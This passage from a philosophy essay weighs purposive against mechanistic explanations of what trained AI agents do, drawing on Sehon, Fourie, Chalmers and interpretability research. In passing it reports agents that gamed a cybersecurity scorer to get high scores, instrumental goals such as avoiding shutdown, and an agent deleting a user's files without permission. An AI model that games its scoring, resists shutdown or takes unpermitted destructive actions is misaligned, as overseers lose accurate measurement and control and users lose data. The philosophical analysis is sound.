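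Fourie (2025) also holds, in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, that the ends of AI systems come from outside them. The idea comes from Aristotle, who thought that an oak tree grows and reproduces by its own nature, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. A wooden bed can burn, but it does so because it is made of wood, not because it is a bed. On Fourie's view, an AI system is a very complicated artifact that gets its ends from design, training and use.

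Fourie discusses instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it reach other goals. Standard examples are getting more resources and avoiding being switched off. He explains them by what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams in a suitable arrangement, though nothing in the nature of a brick requires a house. Similarly, an agent with a long job and a small disk must get more space to finish, whether or not any designer thought of that. Fourie concludes that such goals are features of goal-directed artifacts, not bugs that engineers could remove, so people have to manage them, for example by having systems plan less far ahead.

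The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. A house needs walls, but they can be brick, timber or stone. Similarly, the job needs disk space, but the agent could compress a file, ask the user for a larger disk or delete something without permission. The end requires that *some* means be available, but which one the agent uses depends on its training, and training can make the harmful ones less likely.

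### Running past the coin

Fourie's survey of research on instrumental goals covers goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them for a goal other than the one it was trained on. He cites Langosco and colleagues, who in their best-known example rewarded a video game agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it, jumped over the obstacles and went to the right-hand end.

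The designers' goal was for the agent to get the coin. Popa could describe the run as a failure to achieve that goal and recommend better training. She says something similar about a robot on Mars that learns new ways of getting around and falls into a hole, which defeats the purpose of sending it. But the robot in the hole isn't skillfully pursuing another goal, and the game agent seems to be. Going to the end of the level is not a sub-goal in Popa's sense, because it doesn't help the agent get the coin. Either the agent has a goal that no human gave it, or it only has a habit of moving right. Researchers could find out more by putting the end of the level on the left. If the agent turned around, we would have better reason to say that it was trying to reach the end.

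Hypothetical necessity explains how the behavior arose. In training, the agent had to reach the end of the level to get the coin. In the new levels it didn't have to, but it went there anyway. Fourie also allows that some apparent goals arise by accident, as when Aristotle's man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. In this sense, the designers' choice of levels taught the agent to go right by accident. But the man can't expect to meet his debtor every week, whereas the agent will probably run past the coin in the next level too. The accident explains only how the agent came to go right, so we still need to explain what it is doing now.

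Wright's account does worse. The agent learned to run to the right because doing so led to coins, so if his conditions refer to that history, it runs to the right in order to get the coin even as it passes it. Sehon's counterfactual test gives a better answer. The researchers moved the coin and the agent did not follow it, so getting the coin was not its goal. (He would still hesitate to call the game program an agent, since it is hard to see what value the end of a level could have for it.)

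Fourie's account works better for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Given what they believed about their tasks, learning how the scorer worked was nearly necessary for a high score. Popa would call this a sub-goal, and it did serve the goal of a high score. But it defeated the humans' goal in scoring the agents, which was to measure how good they were at cybersecurity tasks.

The score can depart from what the designers want in several ways. Fourie lists three that Pan and colleagues distinguished, and each could affect an agent that tidies records:

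- The score counts the right things in the wrong proportions. It gives so much weight to speed that the agent skips the backup.
- The score measures something that usually goes with what the designers want. It counts files as a measure of untidiness, so the agent packs everything into one enormous file.
- The score covers only some of the relevant cases. It checks the sales folder, and the agent moves its clutter into another one.

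In each case the designers chose the score but not the goal the agent learned from it. "Human goals" fairly describes what the designers were trying to instill, but it can be a poor guide to what the agent will do.

### Beth's new values

Sehon equates free, responsible and goal-directed action, and on his view the origin of a goal makes no difference to whether an action is free. According to the review of his 2016 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that the causal history of a piece of behavior and whether it is a free action are "fundamentally independent issues". If he is right, determinism does not threaten free will. *No Easy Compatibilism* mentions his view, along with one of List's, among several novel attempts to reach that conclusion.

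The reviewer tests Sehon's view with a story from Alfred Mele. Ann is an extremely industrious philosopher, and her colleague Beth works less hard. The dean wants Beth to work more, so he has neurologists secretly implant Ann's values in her. Beth can't get rid of the new values except in extraordinary circumstances. On her first day after the operation, she does philosophy for fourteen hours. The change surprises her, but she decides that her old life must have grown stale. She examines her values, finds that they support a life of philosophical work, and embraces it wholeheartedly.

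Mele thinks Beth is not responsible for her day's work, and the reviewer agrees. Yet by Sehon's tests it is a very clear case of free action, because Beth's behavior suits her goal, the goal is of value to her, and the counterfactuals hold. The reviewer adds that Sehon himself says free will requires our reasons to be *ours* and not "outside us and beyond our control". The obvious way to explain why Beth's reasons are not her own is to mention how she got them, which is a fact about causal history.

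Philosophers disagree about this in many cases besides Sehon's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* contrasts internalists, who judge an agent's freedom by her psychology as it is, with externalists, who also ask how she acquired it. Sehon is an internalist. Internalists can point out that nobody chooses her first values and that Ann presumably got hers from parents and teachers.

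However, Beth's case does little damage to Sehon's theory of *action*. She sits at her desk in order to write philosophy, unlike the climber whose hand slips. Her case casts doubt on Sehon's claim that agents are always responsible for actions they do for a goal. He could give up that claim and still explain what Beth does by its purpose.

### Holding trained systems responsible

All of a trained system's values, if it has any, came from a process that other people designed. Even if implanted values excuse Beth, trained ones may not excuse the system completely, because Beth had values of her own before the operation. A large part of what seems wrong in the story is that the neurologists replaced them without consulting her. A system that starts from random weights has no earlier values for training to replace, so in this respect it is more like a child than like Beth. But if a company retrains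 a cautious finished model to be bolder, the later model is related to the earlier one roughly as Beth is to her former self.

Sehon equates acting for goals with being responsible, so a trained system that acted for goals in the full sense would be responsible for what it did, however it got those goals. It would be simpler to drop this equation than to deny that software ever acts for goals, as some people will in response. We could then say that the agent deleted the file to free up space without deciding whether anyone should blame it.

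Popa thinks that only human beings are responsible for what AI systems do, because humans set the systems' goals. She is answering Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Neither the designers nor the operators can foresee everything such a machine will learn to do, so it may seem unfair to blame any of them. His examples include a robot toy that learns to race around an apartment and injures a child. Popa replies that the makers wanted the toy to entertain children without endangering them, and that they should have designed and tested it to do so. She adds that the people who approved a system may share the responsibility.

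She is probably right about the toy, but it doesn't matter much whose goal the toy was pursuing. If a dog bites the mail carrier because its owner left the gate open, we hold the owner responsible, even though the bite wasn't her goal. A man who is paid to burn down a warehouse and does so is responsible for the fire, even though the goal came from the person who hired him. So we can blame a company for failing to test its agent without first deciding whether the agent's goal was the company's. The dean and the neurologists would likewise be responsible for what they did to Beth, even if she was responsible for her fourteen hours of work.

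## Purpose explanations beside explanations of internal mechanism

Training explains how an agent came to delete files from full disks. Engineers can also examine the trained system and ask which internal states produced a particular command. If they found that a state amounting to a desire for more disk space produced it, they would have the kind of cause that a causal theory of action requires. In 1998, when neural networks were tiny by today's standards, Sehon used them to argue that everyday explanations of action never required such states. He started from the work of three philosophers who had drawn a more startling conclusion from the same networks.

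### A memory with no separate memories

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if networks of a certain kind turn out to be the right model of human memory, people have no beliefs. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and they concluded that it didn't exist when a better theory had no place for it. Beliefs and desires could also turn out not to exist.

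The danger comes from an assumption that Ramsey and colleagues find in everyday psychology and call propositional modularity. The assumption is that beliefs and desires are separate states, each with its own content, that help to cause what people think and do. A person can therefore lose one and keep the rest. When Henry wakes from a nap, he may have forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. One state can also cause an action while another that could have caused it plays no part. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. If she goes there, everyday psychology allows that only the wish to see her assistant caused her to go, even though she might have gone for the e-mail if she hadn't wanted to see him. Davidson's challenge concerns this kind of case, described here in his causal terms.

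Ramsey and colleagues wanted to show what a memory without separate beliefs could be like, so they trained a small network to judge whether sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", were true. The network had 16 input units, 4 units in the middle and one output unit, and it received each sentence as a string of ones and zeros. Training adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also judged some new sentences correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

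No part of this network stores the information that dogs have fur. Each verdict depends on many weights, which also affect the network's other verdicts. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the information about one sentence played a part in the network's verdict on another. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but none of the differences could be identified as the belief that fish have eggs. In an older kind of model, which gives each fact its own labeled node, a programmer could add the fact about fish without changing anything else.

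Ramsey and colleagues did not claim that human memory works like their network, and they expected some readers to reject such networks rather than accept that people have no beliefs. They also restricted their argument to networks meant to model thinking itself, not the machinery it runs on. The restriction matters because contents can be separate even when their storage is scattered. A word processor may spread one sentence over many memory addresses, but a programmer who understands the system can erase that sentence and no other. Critics suggested that networks might store separate beliefs in a similar way. Ramsey and colleagues thought the critics had to show that this was likely, but conceded that discovering such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument.

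### Sehon's argument from networks

Sehon agrees that networks of this kind contain no separate beliefs that could act as causes. But he thinks that people would still have beliefs and act for reasons if their brains worked like that. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If such networks are right about human beings, beliefs and desires are not separate causes of behavior.
2. Everyday psychology does not commit us to thinking that such networks are wrong about human beings.
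3. So everyday psychology does not commit us to thinking that beliefs and desires are separate causes of behavior.
4. The causal theory implies that everyday psychology does commit us to this.
5. So the causal theory misdescribes everyday psychology.

Ramsey and colleagues claim that the networks leave no room for beliefs to act as separate causes, and they answer two objections. The first is that a belief is the pattern of activity that a sentence produces in the network's middle units. They reply that beliefs last longer than these patterns. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but the pattern exists only while the network is processing that sentence. The second objection is that a belief is the network's lasting tendency to produce the pattern. They reply that all these tendencies depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is idle.

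These replies work better for long-held beliefs than for intentions to act now, which the causal theory depends on most. An intention to go upstairs now doesn't have to last for years, so a passing pattern could be one.

Sehon seems to be right that everyday psychology would survive the news that human brains resemble the small network. A woman who read this in the newspaper would hardly stop saying that she went upstairs to get her shoes. But continuing to talk this way wouldn't show what people had assumed before the news. People still say that the sun rises, although most of those who said it two thousand years ago meant it literally.

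Alice is a harder test than the woman with the shoes. Everyday psychology assumes that there is usually an answer to which wish led her to go to the office. Ramsey and colleagues think this question has no clear meaning for a mind like their network. Sehon therefore has to give it a meaning that doesn't involve separate causes, and he tries to do so with counterfactuals. On his account, if Alice would have gone to the library had her assistant been there, she went to the office to see him. This part of the argument therefore depends on Sehon's answer to Davidson's challenge and can't independently support that answer.

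The claim that the causal theory requires *separate* causes is the most doubtful. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) defends everyday psychology against the threat from networks without denying that it tries to describe the inner causes of behavior. If her defense succeeds, networks don't threaten the causal theory. Stoutland thinks many everyday explanations are causal in a different sense from explanations in physical science. On his view, the lack of a suitable physical part would not show that they aren't causal. Many causes outside psychology also lack a separate part. For example, a recession can close a shop even though the recession is not a separate part of the economy.

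Causal theorists still need Alice's wishes to be separate to some degree. If one wish moved her and the other did not, it must be possible in principle to change one and leave the other more or less as it was. But this does not require each wish to have its own place in the network.

Even if Sehon's argument succeeds, it counts only against what Capraru calls conceptual causalism, the claim that causation is part of the concept of acting for a reason. People could explain one another's actions without assuming anything about what happens inside the person acting, and that person's reasons could still turn out to be causes.

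### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

In 1990, philosophers could only guess what a network with billions of weights would contain. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability now study such networks directly. They know every number in the system exactly, can repeat any run, and can alter any state, but often still don't understand how the system does what it does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the explanations it seeks. Such an explanation must meet four conditions:

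- It is *model-level*. It concerns the network that turns text into scores, and not the larger system that picks words and carries out commands.
- It is *ontic*. It refers to things that are really there, not to convenient fictions.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*. It follows the process step by step from cause to effect without gaps.
- It is *falsifiable*. Some possible observation would show that it is wrong.

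Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with "telic" ones, which cite a purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood." "It deleted the file to free up space" is therefore not a mechanistic explanation. They are defining the boundaries of a field, and they say that work outside it can be useful. The explanation by purpose would meet some of their conditions. It is falsifiable, since engineers can move the goal and see whether the agent follows, and Sehon would insist that goals are real.

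The definition also requires an explanation to match a system's internal steps, not only its outputs. Suppose one program multiplies numbers by repeated addition and another looks up the answers in a table. They always give the same answers, so an account of the first would predict the second's answers perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say the account is not faithful to the second program, because the steps are different. Sehon's explanations aren't meant to be faithful in this sense. If two agents behaved alike in all possible circumstances and had the same things to gain, he would have no reason to assign them different goals, however different they were inside.

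Purposes may be harder to keep out of the field than the definition suggests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of understanding a machine that processes information. The lowest level covers the hardware, the middle level covers the steps of the calculation, and the highest covers the goal of the calculation and why it is appropriate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations at the upper two levels. Saying that part of a calculator "carries the one" does more than list voltages, because the description makes sense only if the calculator is supposed to be adding. But this is the purpose of a part within a calculation, and a part of an agent can have a purpose even if the agent has none.

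### Chalmers's log of thoughts

The philosopher David Chalmers wants researchers to find beliefs and goals inside AI systems, not just the steps of a calculation. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that it isn't enough to know which concepts are active in a system. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the whole sentence isn't enough either, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

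He therefore proposes a "thought logging" system, which would use facts about an AI system's calculations and surroundings to keep a running list of what it believes, wants and intends. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, the judgment (with 80 percent confidence) that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A fuller version would also record the system's reasons by linking a later attitude to earlier ones that played a substantial part in forming it.

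Chalmers avoids the question of whether software has a mind. He says that even a thermostat has a goal in some sense, and he is willing to replace "belief" and "desire" with broader notions that don't require a mind. He also denies that a system needs an architecture built around beliefs and desires to have them. On this point he sides with Sehon against Ramsey and colleagues.

But his log records reasons as causes, much as Davidson understands them. If the agent with the full disk wanted both space and tidiness, the log would link the deletion to whichever desire helped cause it. Sehon could accept such a log as a record of causes and still deny that it shows what the agent was trying to do. Chalmers's test for desire is closer to Sehon's principles. A system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. This is nearly the same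 as (R1), and it doesn't mention causes inside the system.

Nobody has built a thought logger, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. He reviews several methods that might contribute to one:

- Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, and then trained a second program to read the position from the network's internal activity. The program could tell, for instance, whether there was a black piece on a particular square. When the researchers changed the activity so that it stood for a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece.
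- Meng and colleagues looked for the part of a language model that makes it continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They found an important middle layer and adjusted it to produce "Rome". The altered model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".
- Anthropic researchers re-described the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet as a list of up to 34 million features, of which only about a hundred were active at a time. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Just under half of the features seemed to have an intelligible meaning, though Claude itself did the interpreting.

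Most of these results concern beliefs or concepts. In January 2025, Chalmers found it unclear how any of the methods would detect goals, except perhaps when a model states its goals in written reasoning, and such reasoning is often unfaithful. Researchers can check a program that reads Othello positions by looking at the board, but they have no comparable way to look up what goals a system has.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

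Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported finding something closer to a goal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found patterns in the model for possible rhyme words, including "rabbit", before it had written any of the second line. One might have expected the model to look for a rhyme only after writing most of the line, because it produces one fragment of text at a time.

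When they then suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". When they inserted the pattern for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green", although "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

When the researchers inserted "green", the model changed the words leading up to it so that the line made sense with its new ending, rather than just putting "green" at the end of the old line. This is the kind of evidence Sehon's counterfactual test requires, behavior that changes when reaching the goal requires something else. A causal theorist will welcome the result at least as much, because the researchers changed the goal by changing an internal state, and that state shaped the whole line. By contrast, when Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply and made the model accept it as intended, the state that resembled an intention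 had nothing to do with the word's appearance.

This is a modest goal. The pattern lasted for one line of verse, and there is no evidence that the model would give up anything to write "rabbit". The experiment also doesn't show that the agent with the full disk had a similar pattern for freeing up space. Such a pattern may be much harder to recognize, because it wouldn't stand for a word the agent is about to write.

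### Whether these are the missing causes

Ramsey and colleagues said that networks like theirs contain no states that are separate, have a content, and cause some results but not others. The pattern for "rabbit" seems to have all three features. Researchers can suppress it and the model can still write verse, it stands for a particular word, and it affects the ending of this couplet but presumably not the model's next answer about tax law. The pattern for a piece on the Othello board is another good candidate.

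Each of these patterns may be spread over thousands of units, all of which also take part in other patterns. But Ramsey and colleagues did not require a separate item to be in one place. They counted a sentence scattered through a computer's memory as separate if a programmer could erase it alone. They also said that a network has at most one pattern of activity at a time. This is true of the total pattern, but in Claude 3 Sonnet the total pattern combined about a hundred features, and researchers could turn a single feature up or down.

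The case for long-held beliefs is more doubtful. The model altered to "believe" that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome gave answers that fit some consequences of that claim but missed an obvious one. A person who believed it would show the belief whichever way the question was put. So the researchers had changed something more limited than a belief, such as a habit of continuing sentences about the tower in a certain way. This is some evidence for Ramsey and colleagues' picture, at least for lasting information.

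Large language models therefore don't fall neatly into the class of networks that Ramsey and colleagues had in mind. They learn from examples and spread information over many weights, like the small network, but they also form temporary states that a researcher can change one at a time. The temporary states matter more for explaining an action, because the agent's standing knowledge about disks is the same on days when it deletes nothing.

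None of this refutes Sehon's 1998 argument, which depends on what *would* follow if the networks had no separate causes and on what everyday psychology assumes. Discoveries about language models do not bear directly on either. But they do make the argument less useful to someone who wants to explain the behavior of trained systems, because that person can no longer assume that a network contains no goal-like state that could serve as a cause.

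### Two explanations of one deletion

Suppose engineers examine the agent with the nearly full disk and trace its command to delete the old file to a pattern that forms when it reads the disk report. If they erase the pattern during a run, the agent almost always keeps the file. If they copy the pattern into a run with an empty disk, the agent deletes the file. After more tests, they find that the pattern forms whenever the report gives a figure above 90 percent.

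They now have at least the beginnings of a mechanistic explanation of the deletion. An observer who knows nothing about the pattern still says that the agent deleted the file to free up space. The table shows what each of them should expect in other circumstances.

| Circumstances | Expected from the purpose | Expected from the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Small disk, 95 percent full, too little room for the job | Deletes the file | Deletes the file |
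| Huge disk, 95 percent full, ample room for the job | Keeps the file | Deletes the file |
| Small disk, 85 percent full, too little room for the job | Deletes the file | Keeps the file, unless something else prompts the deletion |
| Small disk, 95 percent full, delete command disabled | Looks for another way to make room | Unclear without further tracing |

If the agent deletes the file from the huge disk, the observer seems to have been wrong. A teleologist could reply that the agent believes any disk more than 90 percent full is too full for the job. (R1) permits this reply, because its standard for judging an action is what the agent believes. The engineers could test the reply by telling the agent in its input that the job needs two gigabytes and that five hundred are free. If the agent still deletes the file, it becomes hard to attribute the false belief to it, and the deletion looks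 more like a chatbot's compliment to a user who hates compliments.

The observer has the advantage in the last row. Someone who knows the agent's purpose will expect it to compress the file, ask for a bigger disk, or move something to another drive, but won't know which. To predict this from the mechanism, the engineers would have to trace much more of it. The observer may also do better when the machine and the report format are new, because a purpose can carry over to situations that nobody has examined.

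The two explanations also suggest different repairs. If the agent deletes files to make room, the company can give it a larger disk or a list of files it may remove. Knowing the purpose also helps explain why just disabling the delete command could be a poor repair, since the agent has other ways to make room. Engineers who know the mechanism can change the agent itself rather than its circumstances, by erasing the pattern or having the agent pause for permission whenever it forms. But if the same pattern also leads the agent to warn people that their disks are filling up, erasing it will stop the warnings too.

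When people ask who is to blame, they usually start with purpose. Suppose the old file was the only copy of something valuable. Its owner will want to know whether the agent knew this, and whether it accepted the loss to finish the job or overlooked it. A list of patterns can't settle this until someone decides which patterns count as knowing or accepting. After that, the mechanism may provide evidence that the behavior doesn't. If the words "only copy" were in the agent's input, but erasing every trace of them left the scores for its command unchanged, then the agent probably overlooked them. The mechanism is also relevant to the company's share of the blame, because engineers who had found the 90 percent pattern before releasing the agent could not claim that the deletion was unforeseeable.

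Explanations by purpose most often go wrong because a purpose can easily fit the behavior without being the agent's actual purpose. Tidying up is as plausible a purpose for the deletion as freeing space, and an observer who thinks of one may never consider the other. Repeated runs help, but they may leave the purpose of the original deletion unclear, as they did with agent B.

Mechanistic explanations go wrong in less familiar ways. Engineers may give a pattern the wrong label. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to other bridges, and a pattern labeled "disk nearly full" might respond to any high percentage, such as a battery's charge. Engineers may also stop before their explanation is precise enough. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, one can interpret a network only to some degree of precision, and the right degree depends on what the explanation is for. A rough account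 may be enough to steer an agent but not to guarantee that it is safe.

Another risk is that the account is correct but covers too little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that models may think but "only systems behave". Their definition limits mechanistic explanations to the network, which at most gives the delete command a high score. The surrounding program picks the words and removes the file. When a cleanup routine deleted the old export because the agent's plan had filled the memory, a perfect account of the network would have explained the plan but not the deletion. Engineers can also trace the program, but then they are explaining the whole system, which the observer was already doing.

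### What the teleologist concedes

Sehon can accept everything the engineers find, since he expects every action to have a complete causal history. He also has to accept that their explanation may predict the agent's behavior better than his does. Chalmers, who defends explanations by beliefs and goals, says that explanations by algorithm often predict behavior better.

Facts about mechanism can also defeat an explanation by purpose, which is a more awkward concession for Sehon. If the engineers show that the report about the disk had no influence on the command, then the agent would have deleted the file however much room it believed there was, and Sehon's own test implies that it wasn't trying to make room. He can reply, perhaps correctly, that the mechanism is only evidence about the counterfactuals. But his four principles don't mention this kind of evidence, and with software it will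 sometimes be the best available.

The teleologist need not concede that the mechanism makes the purpose superfluous. A complete list of the system's calculations would include the score for the delete command but not the reasons for deleting the file. Chalmers similarly says that such a list could be used to predict what a system does without explaining *why* it did it. He calls himself an explanatory pluralist because he thinks most things have several good explanations. But pluralism is compatible with the causal theory. A driver's haste and a worn tire can both explain a crash, and both are causes. The teleologist therefore needs another argument to show that an explanation by purpose is non-causal and not merely different from the explanation by mechanism.

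### Causes that the question takes for granted

O'Brien (2018), in *Action explanation and its presuppositions*, argues that explaining an action by reasons is not a kind of causal explanation. Her argument doesn't require anyone to deny that mental states cause actions. Causal theorists think that the states which explain an intentional action have both rational features, which show what counted in favor of the action, and causal features, which produced it. O'Brien looks at what people take for granted when they ask for or give such an explanation. She argues that where the rational features explain the action, the causal features are only presupposed. If explaining an action by reasons were a kind of causal explanation, the causal features would have to help explain it.

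An answer can presuppose a fact without explaining by it. Someone who asks "Why did you paint the door green?" takes for granted that the other person did so. The answer "To match the shutters" would make no sense if nobody had painted the door, but the fact that somebody did is not part of the explanation. Similarly, someone who asks why the woman went upstairs may assume that some intention of hers caused her to go. The questioner doesn't know her purpose in going, and "to get her shoes" supplies it.

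This position fits the rhyme experiment well. A reader who asks why the model's line is about hunger can learn that the model was working toward "rabbit", which explains what the earlier words were for. This explanation presupposes that the model's state had some effect on the line, which the researchers confirmed by changing the state. The reader's explanation differs from the researchers', but both can be right.

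A causal theorist will ask about cases with two reasons. If Alice's friends already know that she wanted both to send e-mail and to see her assistant, they know what could be said for going to the office. When they ask why she went, they want to know which wish moved her, and it is hard to see how they could be presupposing the answer to their own question. O'Brien's defender could answer that they presuppose only that whichever reason Alice acted on moved her, and that they are asking which consideration that was. This reply preserves O'Brien's distinction, and a non-causalist who accepts it can still claim that reasons explain actions in their own way. But causation would still determine whether the answer to the friends' question is true, so the non-causalist would have accepted Davidson's answer to his challenge.
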